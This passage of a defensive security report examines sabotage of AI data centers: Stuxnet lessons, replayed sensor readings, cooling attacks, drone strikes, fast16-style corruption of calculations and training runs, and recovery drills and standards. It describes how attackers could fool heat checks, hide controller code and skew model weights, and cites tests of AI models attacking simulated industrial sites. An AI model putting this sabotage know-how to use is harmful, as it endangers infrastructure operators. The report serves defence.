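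A harder problem is that the attacker's code may run inside the controller, where it could see the random signal. Parameshwaran and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see it. Stuxnet's valve payload ran inside the controller, between the plant's program and the equipment, so it could have read every command. Its 21-second recording would still have failed this kind of check, because it couldn't respond to new commands. But a later attacker could write code that reads each command, calculates how the temperature should respond and displays the result. For a simple cooling loop, the formula in the heat check would provide much of that calculation.

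Chen and colleagues describe another approach, in which the sensor encodes each measurement with a random number and the receiver decodes it with a matching one. This could expose a replayed recording even if the attacker understood the equipment perfectly. But the sensor and receiver have to share the random numbers in advance or over an extra channel, and most existing building sensors would need new hardware.

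The staff can also create a disturbance without using the cooling controllers, by changing the load on the servers. Pausing 40 percent of the servers for 15 minutes would reduce the heat from 10 MW to about 6 MW, if paused servers used almost no power, and would lose as much computing as stopping the whole site for six minutes. Training runs have to pause for maintenance anyway, so the staff could often do the test then without losing any more computing. They should choose the time without entering it in the BMS, and keep the electrical meters on a network that the cooling controllers can't read. Otherwise, malware in the controllers could detect the drop in load and lower its false temperatures to match.

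## Estimating the attacker's effort and comparing other ways to stop the site

Attackers would need a detailed model of the site and somewhere to test their malware to fool meters, sensors and chips all at once. The attackers at Natanz had to pay for both. Attacking an AI data center's controls would probably cost much less, mainly because anyone can buy the equipment. A government that wants to slow a rival's AI work could instead bomb the building or corrupt the computation. Corrupting the computation would come closer to Stuxnet's purpose than causing a cooling failure would.

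### What the Natanz attackers had to know

Langner argues that nobody could have learned enough about Natanz from its network traffic and computer settings alone. The attackers also had to understand the enrichment process and the workarounds that kept it going with such poor centrifuges.

| Knowledge | Use at Natanz | Equivalent at an AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment models | Code for two Siemens controllers and two makes of frequency converter | Makes and software versions of chillers, PLCs and relays |
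| Wiring | Which valve or sensor each number in the controller's memory stood for | Control drawings and the BMS points list |
| Normal operation | Waiting until the pressures were in the expected range | Temperatures, flows and power use at different stages of a training run |
| Protective systems | Keeping the exhaust valves shut as the pressure rose | Limits inside chillers, relays and servers |
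| Operator habits | Counting on staff to treat isolated centrifuges as routine | Which alarms staff ignore, and what they reset without investigating |

The attackers knew the plant in great detail. For example, the attack code used the plant's own numbers, 16 to 21, for a group of extra pressure sensors.

Iran made some of this information public. Langner worked out valve labels, pressures and the layout of a cascade from control room footage on Iranian television. A press photograph from 2008 shows a screen with two centrifuges isolated while the rest of the cascade keeps running. But the first version of Stuxnet was already in Iran by then, so its developers must have had other sources, such as the Dutch agency's mole. The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), by David Sanger, describes another source, a small program called a "beacon" that the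 attackers wanted to place in the plant's computers to map how they controlled the centrifuges.

A beacon is harder to use at an isolated site because somebody has to carry the data it collects off the site. Documents held elsewhere may be easier to get. In the United States, for instance, applications for air-quality permits often list the make and size of a data center's backup generators. Langner says attackers would start with a plant's safety studies, which explain how its equipment can fail dangerously. Assessors should find out who has copies of these studies.

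### Rehearsals on real centrifuges

Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program in 2003 and handed over centrifuges of the same basic type as Iran's. According to The New York Times, the United States stored them at a weapons laboratory in Tennessee and later borrowed some for "destructive testing." The organizers split the work among several national laboratories so that even trusted staff would not realize what it was for. In these tests, the malware waited for days or weeks, then broke the rotors by abruptly changing their speed.

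Broad, Markoff and Sanger (2011), in *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay*, had earlier reported tests at Dimona, the center of Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons program. Their sources said Israel ran centrifuges there nearly identical to those at Natanz. Such machines were hard to get working. When the Tennessee laboratory sent some to Britain for a joint testing program, the British could not get them to spin properly.

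All of this comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources. Sanger's sources describe early tests that changed the rotors' speed, but the oldest known version of Stuxnet closed valves. An earlier version that changed the speed may have existed and never been found, or the sources may have merged different stages of the operation. Langner's view that the attackers must have rehearsed with real uranium gas also has technical support, because changes in pressure and speed affect a full centrifuge very differently from an empty one.

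Broad and colleagues also suggest that the attackers benefited from a study of Siemens controllers by Idaho National Laboratory, which had run the Aurora generator test. Siemens cooperated on the study and calls it routine security work. The study began in early 2008, when the first version of Stuxnet was already in Iran, so it could have helped only with later versions.

### The billion-dollar claim

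According to SecurityWeek, former CIA director Michael Hayden told a source for de Volkskrant's 2024 investigation that Stuxnet cost between $1 billion and $2 billion to develop. Malware researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen doubted the figure. Graham Cluley, who writes about computer security, found it hard to take seriously without an explanation of how anyone had calculated it.

The code alone can't have cost a billion dollars. Falliere and colleagues guessed in 2011 that it took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting managers and testers. Ten people at $400,000 a year each would cost $2 million for six months. Even if that estimate is ten times too low, almost all of Hayden's billion must have paid for other things, such as agents, front companies, centrifuge laboratories and later versions of the malware. He may have meant the whole Olympic Games operation.

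The figure is therefore a poor guide to what another attack would cost. An intelligence agency that already has agents and a stock of software exploits doesn't have to pay for them again. Langner's estimate that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack is more useful, because an attacker who only wanted to stop a data center could skip most of that work.

### Whether an AI site would cost less to attack

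Attackers would probably save the most effort on test equipment. Governments restrict centrifuge sales and watch for buyers, but anyone can buy a chiller controller or protective relay, often secondhand. Attackers could rehearse a shutdown on a workbench by connecting real controllers to simulated sensors. To learn how to break a compressor, they would need real chillers, which are expensive but much easier to get than uranium hexafluoride.

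The attacker also benefits when plants share suppliers. Langner observes that a few companies supply the control systems for each industry, and that an engineer who knows a system from one plant can use most of that knowledge at another. He thinks an attacker would do better to hire such engineers, who often earn little and work unpleasant shifts, than to teach hackers how a plant works. In the recent French supermarket attack, the same method worked at hundreds of sites.

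AI companies also reuse designs to speed up construction. Suppose attackers spend $30 million learning to disable one standard cooling plant and another $5 million adapting the attack to each site. Attacking one site would cost $35 million, but attacking ten would cost $80 million, or $8 million each. Disabling several sites at once would also make it harder for the owner to move a training run elsewhere. Natanz offered no such savings because Iran had only one plant of that kind.

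Other factors add to the attacker's work. Two buildings may have identical chillers, but a contractor usually writes a separate program to coordinate them in each building, with different labels and wiring. Sites also keep changing after they open. Iran's changes to its cascades would have made the valve attack useless, and AI sites may change faster, since new generations of chips often need more power and different cooling.

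Changing workloads make hidden attacks especially difficult, although a command that simply stops the pumps works at any load. The valve payload waited until the cascades had been running steadily, but a data center's power use can drop by several megawatts when a job ends, so malware that needed steady conditions might wait a long time. Readings recorded on a busy afternoon would also look wrong if they were replayed after the load fell.

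Only the crude shutdown therefore becomes much cheaper. A capable state that already had a way into the site could probably prepare one for millions of dollars rather than a billion. Secretly wearing out the chillers over months could still cost many times as much, because the attackers would need an accurate model of the specific building and would have to keep it up to date.

### What AI adds for the attackers

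A lack of knowledge about industrial equipment still seems to hold many attackers back. According to Help Net Security, the network company Cato Networks recorded more than 235,000 automated requests to read values over Modbus between September and November 2025, aimed at 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries. All the attempts to change values came from a single machine. AI could help more attackers go from finding controllers to manipulating them.

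Profero believes it already has. Moyal, its head, told NPR that the intruders at the Israeli food plant went very quickly from playing with the refrigeration system to fully understanding its configuration. They then tried more configurations in a short time than he thinks a human could.

This is an inference from how fast the intruders worked. The second observation is weak evidence, because an ordinary script can try hundreds of settings in a minute without AI. The quick progress from simple changes to effective ones is more suggestive, but a refrigeration engineer working with the hackers could also explain it. To settle the question, investigators would need something like the intruders' conversations with an AI model, and Moyal did not mention any.

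Controlled tests are easier to interpret. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested AI models on a seven-step attack to disrupt a simulated industrial site. It told the models to attack and gave them a computer with access to the site's network, which had no active defenders. The latest models in the study, from early 2026, completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and the best attempt reached three.

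The results soon improved. When the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that spring, the model at first failed to finish because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, not on the industrial equipment. A newer version of the model then completed the whole attack in some attempts. AI models have improved further since then, so an assessor should assume that attackers can get expert help with industrial controllers.

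The models in these tests had network access, which an isolated site would not provide. They could try a command, see what happened and try again, as the intruders in Israel did. Against a site with no return channel, AI would be most useful during preparation. Attackers could use it to read the manuals for every device, analyze the built-in software of a controller they had bought, and help build a simulation of the cooling plant. It could not reveal recent changes that a contractor had made inside the building.

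### Why a hidden shutdown is hard to achieve

Slow losses suited the attackers at Natanz. One of the planners told The New York Times that they expected the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or their own incompetence. But when an AI cluster stops, the staff running the job know within seconds and will want an explanation.

Individual failures are common, however. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a training run on up to 16,384 chips that was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about eight times a day, mostly because of faulty hardware. A saboteur might hope to hide a few more failures among these, as the attackers did at Natanz.

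The owner would lose little from a few extra interruptions. If each one wastes half an hour, one extra interruption a day takes up about 2 percent of the time. To waste 10 percent, the saboteur would need to cause about five extra interruptions a day, raising the total from eight to 13. Somebody would probably investigate, especially if the failures kept happening in the racks supplied by one coolant distribution unit.

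Many attackers don't want to hide. At the Israeli food plant, the office printers produced threatening messages while the refrigeration was failing. Discovery doesn't necessarily end such a campaign. Langner warns that protecting similar targets after an open attack may take well over a year, and the attackers could strike again in the meantime.

### Sabotage as deterrence

A state might also want its rivals to know that it can sabotage their AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that this threat could stop governments from racing to build AI far more capable than people. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

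Hendrycks and his coauthors call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. If one state came close to building such an AI, its rivals would fear that the state would dominate them or lose control of the system, so they would disable the project before it was finished. Since each major power could do this to the others, none could expect to win by racing. Hendrycks and his coauthors think this already describes the leading AI powers, because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

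The strategy has several levels of escalation. The first after spying is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with a project or hackers degrade the training so that the finished AI performs poorly. The paper compares this level to Stuxnet. At a higher level, a state whose subtler methods had failed would openly attack chip cooling or nearby power plants. The level after that is bombing the data center. To keep the system stable, the paper recommends that states make these levels clear to each other and build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

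Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that nobody has defined which AI projects would justify an attack, and that sabotage might not reliably stop a project. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals can count chips and measure power use but may miss an important advance in software. They may also mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one and attack it.

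Stuxnet's history mostly supports the critics, because the attack delayed Iran's program but did not stop it. It also could not deter the Iranians while they blamed their own workmanship and didn't know they were being attacked. To make a threat, an attacker has to reveal some of what it can do, which helps the rival find the malware.

Strict isolation would make it harder for rivals to learn what a site was training, and without an agent inside they could not be sure of carrying out a threat to shut it down. Deterrence may not require certainty, though, because a government might hold back from an AI project worth hundreds of billions of dollars if it saw a fair chance of losing the project.

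### The claim that attacks are cheap

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the best-known claim about how easily someone could disable these sites, warning that relatively cheap attacks could put leading AI data centers out of action for months. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security, wrote the report after visiting a major company's data center with former special forces personnel and interviewing operators and security officials. They also reported hearing of an attempted attack on one component of an AI data center that would have shut down the whole site for months if it had worked.

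Outsiders can't check the claim because the component, the site and most of the sources are unnamed. It is plausible for any part that takes a long time to replace, and the attacker would not have to use software. In April 2013, gunmen with rifles damaged 17 large transformers at the Metcalf electrical substation in California. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, but the repairs took 27 days and the damage exceeded $15 million, far more than the ammunition would have cost.

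But estimates like this usually cover only the final step. The attackers also have to learn which component matters, get close to it and accept the consequences if someone identifies them. For a state, those consequences may be the greatest burden. At a site with spare transformers and good guards, the same cheap attack might achieve little. Assessors can still test Gladstone's claim against their own site by identifying each part whose loss alone would stop it for months and checking how close an outsider can get to that part.

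### The drone strikes in the Gulf

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the Gulf with drones. Fortune (2026) mentions the attacks in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon reported that drones directly hit two of its sites there and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, also caused damage. Amazon said the attacks damaged buildings and cut off power, and that water from fire suppression damaged some equipment.

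TRENDS Research & Advisory, a think tank in Abu Dhabi, writes that the two sites in the Emirates were destroyed, which goes well beyond Amazon's description. It also says Iran wanted to weaken the AI systems that opposing armed forces used. Iran may well have had that aim, but outsiders can't tell how much military work ran in those buildings.

These attackers needed little of the knowledge listed in the table for the Natanz attack. They needed the buildings' locations, and an air gap would not have stopped them. Common estimates of the price of an Iranian Shahed drone range from $20,000 to $50,000, so $1 billion would buy at least 20,000 of them. Even if air defenses shot down most of a large group, the attack could be far cheaper than a project like Stuxnet.

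However, Iran was already at war and its targets were within range. A drone attack on a data center in Virginia or Texas during peacetime would be an act of war against the United States, and investigators would quickly try to trace the drones. A government that wants to avoid such a confrontation would find malware more attractive. For a data center near a possible war zone, the owner may get more protection from a second site in another region than from further securing the cooling controllers.

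### Fast16 and the wrong answers

Unlike Stuxnet and the drones, the fast16 malware falsified the results of calculations and left machinery alone. The security company SentinelOne published the first analysis in April 2026, but the main program dates from August 2005, before the attackers registered the internet domains for Stuxnet. According to Zetter's Zero Day article *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, SentinelOne's researchers tried for years to decipher the code before AI helped them work out its purpose.

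The following month Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed two of the programs the malware attacked, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. Engineers use both to simulate crashes, explosions and other violent events. The malware acted only when the program was modeling high explosives and the simulated material had become denser than uranium can get unless an explosion compresses it.

It then reduced the results that represented pressure. In one form of the attack, the error started at zero and grew steadily with the density. The result would be about 10 percent too low when the density was a tenth above the starting point, and 99 percent too low when the density had doubled. The nuclear expert David Albright told Zero Day that engineers would probably not have found reductions of 1 to 5 percent unusual.

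An engineer who distrusts a result may repeat the calculation on another computer. Fast16 defeated this check by copying itself across the local network, so the second computer would give the same wrong result. SentinelOne, as quoted by The Hacker News, concluded that the attackers wanted equally wrong calculations "across an entire facility."

The attackers also seem to have followed their target's work for a long time. Symantec found separate code for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and the attackers had added support for one older version after supporting a newer one. This order suggests that the engineers went back to the old version when the new one behaved strangely, and that the attackers found out and adapted. If so, the attackers had a continuing source of information about a secret nuclear project.

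Nobody knows how much harm fast16 did. Albright believes that it made successful designs look like failures, wasting the engineers' time and lowering their morale. Symantec is more cautious because the malware changed only some results, which may have left them inconsistent in a way an expert could have noticed. In Symantec's own test, the altered simulation showed more compression than it should have. Even so, engineers who couldn't trust their software would have lost time.

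### Corrupting a training run

An AI data center's product is the result of calculations, so an attack like fast16 would affect it directly. During training, the servers adjust a model's weights in a very long series of small steps. Malware in the training software could add a small, consistent error to those steps. The pumps and breakers would work normally and the chips would stay busy, but the company would end up with a worse model.

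Corrupting the model's weights could delay a training run much longer than a cooling failure would. Suppose a run takes 100 days. If an intruder stops the chillers on day 60 and the site needs three days to recover, the run finishes about three days late. If malware has been corrupting the weights since day 20 and the staff find out on day 60, they have to go back to the copy saved on day 20 and repeat 40 days of work. If they never find out, they may spend months looking for the fault in their own methods.

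This is close to Stuxnet's purpose of slowing a program without letting its engineers find the cause. A disappointing AI model can have many innocent causes, such as poor training data or bad design choices. Chips also make undetected arithmetic errors even without sabotage. Meta attributed six of the 419 interruptions in its Llama 3 run to such errors.

Falsified test scores would resemble fast16 even more closely. The model would be undamaged, but its developers would see poor results and might abandon a good approach. Repeating the tests on a clean computer outside the infected network would expose the deception, but someone would have to think of doing so.

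Such an attack would be difficult in other ways. Training can tolerate a lot of random error, so the malware's errors would have to consistently push the model in the wrong direction. Developers also use small training runs to predict how well a large one should go, and they would notice a large shortfall. Malware that had also infected the small runs could lower the predictions to match, but a sudden decline from last year's results would still look odd. An AI company may also change its training code every day, whereas the attackers behind fast16 had to keep up with about ten software versions over several years.

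The attackers would also have to reach the servers, which an isolated site is likely to guard more closely than its chillers. But new software and training data have to enter the site regularly. A saboteur doesn't need to get anything out, so the SL5 draft's limits on outgoing data would not prevent malware from corrupting a model's weights.

Symantec does not know whether a modern version of fast16 exists. If one reached an AI site, an assessor who checked only the building's controllers would miss it, and so would staff who compare the site's heat output with its electricity use.

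## Limiting damage through separate protection, controller checks and recovery

The owner of an isolated site can't be sure of keeping out every infected file, so the first purchase should be equipment that protects the chillers and generators even when malware has taken over their controllers. Rules for laptops and program changes then make an infection less likely, and independent checks make it easier to find. If these measures fail, the length of the shutdown depends on how well the staff have prepared to recover.

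The table lists the defences in the order an owner would normally adopt them. Mechanical protection is cheapest to include when the owner orders the equipment, and recovery drills can't be run until the plant is finished.

| Defence | Natanz technique it blocks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical cut-outs and hard-wired trips | Pushing machines past their limits through their own controllers | Someone bypasses the device, or nobody tests it |
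| Site-owned laptops and checks on media | Carrying malware in on USB sticks and project files | Scanners miss new malware, or staff make an exception for an urgent repair |
| One-way data export | Sending new versions in on a stick that carries data out | Someone adds a return connection for remote support |
| Approval of controller changes | Changing a program without the owner's knowledge | The workstation alters an approved program while loading it |
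| Comparison with trusted copies | Hiding the new code from technicians | The trusted copy or the computer that reads the controller is infected |
| Recovery plans and drills | Leaving engineers unable to find or remove the cause | Copies are out of date, or staff have never practiced |

As soon as its meters work, a site can start comparing heat with electricity use to detect replayed readings, which none of these defences detects.

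### Limits that software cannot change

A chiller's mechanical high-pressure cut-out contains a small diaphragm or bellows with a spring behind it. If the refrigerant pressure gets too high, it pushes the diaphragm far enough to open an electrical contact, which cuts power to the compressor's main switch. The compressor can run only when the controller sends a start signal and this contact is closed. Malware that keeps sending the signal still can't close the contact. Many cut-outs also stay open until someone presses a reset button at the machine, so malware can't restart the compressor repeatedly.

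Similarly, a hard-wired trip uses a switch on the machine to open a circuit directly, with no program or network message in between. Overload devices on large motors are a common example. A timer relay can keep a compressor from restarting until it has rested for a set time. This would limit the wear from an attack that starts the compressor too often, which the heat comparison can't detect.

At Natanz, a mechanical valve that opened into the dump pipe at a fixed pressure would probably have defeated the first payload, because no program could have held it shut. A separate device that cut the motors' power above a certain frequency would have prevented the second payload's overspeed attack but not its slowdown. Cutting the power might also have broken some rotors, because they would have coasted down through their critical speeds.

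Data center machinery is easier to protect because a chiller can normally stop suddenly without breaking. An attacker may still force a shutdown by driving the chiller to the limit that trips its protective cut-out. Staff can reset the cut-out the same day, whereas a new compressor may take months to arrive.

The owner also has to decide what each valve does when it loses power. The National Academies' *The Gates Are Open* (2024) reports a talk by Joe Bush of the US Army Corps of Engineers, who called this designing for graceful failure. In military buildings in Texas, the cooling valves open fully when the power fails, while in Fairbanks, Alaska, they close so that the building doesn't get too cold. Bush warned that the choice isn't always so clear, because heat from people and computers can make a building need cooling even in winter. Cooling valves in a server hall should usually stay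 open when they lose power, whatever the climate.

A cut-out can fail because a technician, after several false trips, bridges it with a short piece of wire to keep the machine running and then forgets to remove the wire. It can also jam without anyone noticing. If a cut-out jams once in 50 years on average and technicians test it every year, the chance that it is jammed when an attack comes is about 1 percent. If nobody tests it for ten years, the average chance over that time is about 9 percent. The test has to confirm that the compressor loses power, because the switch can move correctly even when a forgotten wire bypasses it.

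Some protection has to be programmable because the danger depends on several readings at once. In 2017 attackers reached the programmable safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant through its other networks and tampered with them using malware called Triton. Staff had left the controllers' key switch in the position that allows reprogramming. At a data center, protective relays and the systems that manage UPS batteries therefore need their own network and laptop, with no connection that lets the BMS change their settings.

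### Controlling laptops, media and outgoing data

The site should own every laptop that connects to its controllers and never let one leave. Visiting technicians then use the site's laptops instead of their own, though they may still bring files. Each cooling plant needs its own laptop, because one that can reprogram both plants could also infect both. Some manufacturers object to using the site's laptops because they license their service software to their own technicians' computers. The owner should settle this before signing the service contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

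A site can bring in files through a computer that isn't connected to anything else. Staff use it to copy what they need from a visitor's USB stick to one that belongs to the site, and the visitor's stick isn't plugged into any other computer there. Scanning the files helps against common malware but would not have caught Stuxnet in 2007. Holding new files for a month in case a warning appears would not have helped either, because no warning came for years.

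A better check uses a file's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The manufacturer can read out the correct fingerprint by phone. This catches tampering on the way to the site, but not if the file was already infected when the manufacturer calculated the fingerprint. Project files are the greatest concern because the 2007 version spread through them. The owner can keep the master project inside the site and have contractors edit it there, so no project file has to come in.

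Visitors also need an escort. For areas that hold protected AI models, Thiergart and colleagues propose that someone with the highest clearance stay with every vendor, and that the owner log everything the vendor does. An owner could easily extend this rule to the chiller and switchgear rooms. But an escort who doesn't know the equipment won't understand what a technician is doing, so a controls engineer should be present whenever someone connects to a controller.

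The US military's building rules cover some of the less obvious connections. According to Bush, designers must record the make, model and firmware version of every piece of equipment, and every other device it communicates with. They must also disable all wireless functions in control systems, even if this means physically removing the radio.

A one-way gateway for outgoing data typically uses an optical fiber with a transmitter at the inner end and only a receiver at the outer end. Ordinary network software needs replies, so a computer inside collects the readings and sends them without waiting for any. A second computer outside reassembles the data but can't request lost readings, so the inner computer often sends everything more than once.

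The manufacturer's engineers can study the readings and advise by phone, but the site's staff must make any changes. This is slower than a remote login, so someone will eventually suggest adding a modem for support. The assessor should look for such additions and check that the gateway's hardware enforces the direction of data flow. Some products enforce it only in software, which an intruder might change.

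### Approving changes to controllers

A useful change record lists the controller, the engineer, the reason for the change, and the program's fingerprint before and after it. A second engineer should read the new instructions before anyone loads them. Many controllers also have a key switch that blocks reprogramming. If the key normally stays in a locked cabinet, malware on the workstation can't reprogram the controller until staff use the key.

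A second engineer's approval and a key switch on the controller protect less than they seem to. Stuxnet could add its instructions while a technician was loading a program, so a similar attack could exploit a legitimate change. The second engineer approves what the first one wrote, but a compromised workstation could send the controller something different. On many controllers, the key switch works only through the built-in software, so malware that had altered that software could ignore the switch.

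Requiring two people for every action would be dangerous in an emergency. Under the NIST text that Thiergart and colleagues use for their two-person rule, organizations should consider this risk where safety may require an immediate response. A sensible rule would let anyone on shift stop a machine or switch it to manual control, but require two people to load a program. The second person may not be there during a breakdown at night, so the site also needs an emergency procedure, which should end with an independent check of the controller the next day.

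### Comparing the running program with a trusted copy

A trusted copy is a version of the program that the owner has good reason to think is clean. The owner can get it from the programming contractor before the controller reaches the site, have another engineer read it, and store it on a write-once disc. If the contractor's project was already infected, the copy will be infected too, and later comparisons against it will not reveal the infection.

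How the technician reads the controller matters just as much. Suppose the trusted program has 40 parts, and attackers have added three more to the controller and inserted instructions at the start of one of the originals. If the technician reads the program through a workstation with Stuxnet's replacement library, the malware omits the three new parts and the inserted instructions from the copy it returns. The comparison software works correctly, but on false data, so it finds 40 matching parts and the technician certifies that the controller is clean.

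A technician can bypass the workstation by plugging a separate computer directly into the controller. This computer has never opened the site's project files and starts from a read-only disc. In the example, it would list 43 parts, one of them longer than it should be. Reading the controller through the workstation is also useful, because a difference between the two results is strong evidence that the workstation is infected. A reading tool from another supplier, if one exists, also protects against a flaw or malicious code in the manufacturer's software.

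Malware inside the controller's built-in software could still return the original program to any computer that tried to read it. Stuxnet could not do this, but researchers have since built controller malware that can do it in the laboratory. If the owner suspects such malware, the safest response is to replace the controller with a spare and load the trusted program onto the spare.

Comparing programs also misses changed settings, which were all the attackers needed at the Israeli food plant. Staff should therefore compare setpoints, alarm limits and protective limits with an approved list, leaving out values that change during normal operation, such as temperatures and running hours. Otherwise every check will produce hundreds of differences.

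Code like Stuxnet's stays in the controller between attacks, so a program comparison can detect it on any day, unlike a test of the operator display.

A large site may have too many controllers to check them all every month. Suppose malware has infected ten of a site's 200 controllers, and the staff check a random 20 each month. They have about a 66 percent chance of checking at least one infected controller in the first month and about a 96 percent chance within three months. If the malware has infected only one controller, the monthly chance falls to 10 percent. Each month, the staff should therefore check the few controllers that can stop both cooling plants or change a chiller's protective limits, and choose the others at random.

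### Preparing to run without the controller

Governments have recently started telling operators of essential services to prepare for long periods without outside help. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) asks them to be able to isolate their most important OT for three months while keeping services running, and to rebuild it quickly. SecurityWeek reported that CISA set a similar goal in 2026, with isolation lasting weeks or months. According to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*, operators should assume that their vendors may be unreliable and that attackers may already have some access to the OT network.

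An isolated AI site already works without outside networks, but few sites could go three months without a visit from a chiller technician or a delivery of parts. The advice is also useful inside the building. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), in joint guidance with other countries' agencies, explains that isolation points within a critical network can contain an attack and shorten the time needed to remove the attacker. The owner has to build these points in advance, and full physical isolation means vital systems share no infrastructure with other systems. The invented site with two cooling plants would fail this test because both plants depend on the same changeover controller, BMS server and workstation. Its staff need to be able to disconnect plant A from all three while plant B keeps running.

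Disconnecting a plant usually means operating it by hand. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* recommends practicing this and routinely testing fail-safe devices, software backups and standby systems. The selector switches on pump and chiller cabinets need particular attention because the "manual" position connects the motor directly on some cabinets but only sends a request to the controller on others. Operators can check by turning the controller off and seeing whether the pump still starts.

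Staff who rely too much on AI may also forget how to run equipment safely without it, as CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns. This will matter more as data centers give AI more control over their cooling. Manual operation is easier when the heat stays constant, so the staff running the AI job should hold the servers at a steady, reduced load until the controller is back in service.

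To rebuild a controller, the staff need offline copies of its program, settings, passwords, license files and firmware, as well as the programming software that can load them and a computer old enough to run it. The owner should permanently keep the copy made when the controller was commissioned, because attackers may have infected later ones. Restoring a copy onto a spare controller once a year will show whether anything is missing.

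Wiring records save the most time when an attacker has erased the configuration, as the engineers at the Israeli food plant found. If a panel has 300 connections and each takes ten minutes to trace, tracing them all takes 50 hours. With an accurate list and photographs, each connection might take one minute to check, for a total of five hours. Contractors often change a few wires without updating the drawings, so somebody has to compare the list with the panel after each service visit.

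Spare controllers should have the correct firmware installed and stay in sealed packaging. They should ideally come from a different shipment than the installed ones, since tampering at the factory or in transit could affect a whole batch. For chillers and transformers, a spare machine or a guaranteed delivery date is more useful than any backup file.

### An exercise for one cooling plant

The exercise uses the invented site, with 10 MW of heat and 100 cubic meters of water in plant A's cooling loop. An independent check has found unknown code in plant A's controller. The chillers have stopped, but the pumps are still running. The staff may not trust the controller, the BMS or the engineering workstation, and they can't call the manufacturer.

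The time limits depend on how much heat the water can absorb. At full load, the water reaches its limit in about seven minutes. If staff take two minutes to reduce the load to 3 MW, it reaches the limit after about 18 and a half minutes in total. Restarting a chiller by hand in 15 minutes therefore leaves a margin of only about three and a half minutes.

| Task | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the server load | The shift does it within two minutes on its own authority | The shift waits for a manager |
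| Disconnect the controller | It can no longer start or stop anything, and plant B is unaffected | A machine still responds to it, or something in plant B stops |
| Cool the water by hand | One chiller is delivering cold water within 15 minutes, and staff hold the temperature for four hours using gauges on the pipes | The water gets too warm, or staff rely on the BMS display |
| Check the protection | A test of the high-pressure cut-out stops the compressor while the controller is off | The compressor keeps running, or someone has bypassed the cut-out |
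| Rebuild the controller | A spare runs the trusted program within eight hours, and a clean computer confirms the match | A file, password or license is missing, or staff use the suspect workstation |
| Return to automatic control | Every sensor and output matches the wiring record | Staff find an unrecorded wire or a reversed signal |

The four-hour limit, the eight-hour limit and the margin in the 15-minute limit are only reasonable starting points, and an owner should adjust them after the first attempt. If the staff are merely too slow, more practice may be enough. A failure to disconnect the controller, or a cut-out that doesn't work, is more serious because malware could keep causing damage during recovery.

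The site should keep its real cooling running during the exercise. Plant A can carry about 3 MW of the servers' heat while plant B handles the rest and stands ready to take over. An observer ends the exercise if the water reaches an agreed temperature. Staff can first rehearse with no servers on plant A, where they will find any missing keys and mislabeled switches at no risk, but this rehearsal must be short because a chiller can't run for long without heat to remove.

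### Where the standards stand

No published standard yet combines these measures for an AI data center. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Document | Status | Coverage of building controls |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-239, AI data center security | First draft, July 2026; comments closed September 25 | Excluded |
| NIST SP 800-82 Revision 3, OT security | Final, September 2023 | OT in general |
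| NIST SP 800-82 Revision 4 | First draft, September 2026; comments closed November 30 | OT, with more on building automation |
| SL5 version 0.1 | First draft, March 2026 | Room access, but no rules written for cooling or power controllers |

In SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that complete security must include the OT that manages power and cooling, but they leave this to "a correlative initiative," for which their draft gives no date. After the introduction, they use "AI data center" to mean only its computing environment, so someone who skips to the recommendations could easily think they cover the whole building. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* notes that the final version of SP 800-239 may end up in procurement rules and contracts. A site could then meet a contract's requirements for AI data center security without anyone having looked at its chiller controllers.

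NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) remains the latest final edition of SP 800-82, because NIST has released its revision only as a draft. The bulletin announcing the draft, NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), lists an expanded introduction to building automation and more guidance on managing equipment inventories and monitoring networks. It also mentions protecting the systems that manage other systems, which at a data center would include the BMS server and engineering workstation. The guide is probably the best general basis for protecting an AI site's building controls, although NIST did not write it for that purpose.

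The SL5 draft covers little of this so far. Its physical controls cover escorts, entry vestibules and electronic emissions. The one configuration control it specifies covers software on the networks that hold or develop AI models, and its requirement for signed code applies to AI chips. It has no sections on maintenance, removable media or contingency planning. Thiergart and colleagues don't consider those subjects unnecessary. They limited the first version to measures that take years to prepare, and they plan to build the full standard on existing government requirements. But mechanical protection and separate control networks are also hard to add to a finished building, so there is a good case for including them in the next version.

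*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, finds that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training. It says that attacks on operational technology (OT) become more important when the opponent is a state. Yet the short-term recommendations in its summary cover existing NIST controls, model files, server management and plans for AI-specific incidents, but not the building's controllers. The foundation also notes that the value of lost computing time complicates decisions about containment and recovery. This is a good reason to give the night shift authority to reduce the load.

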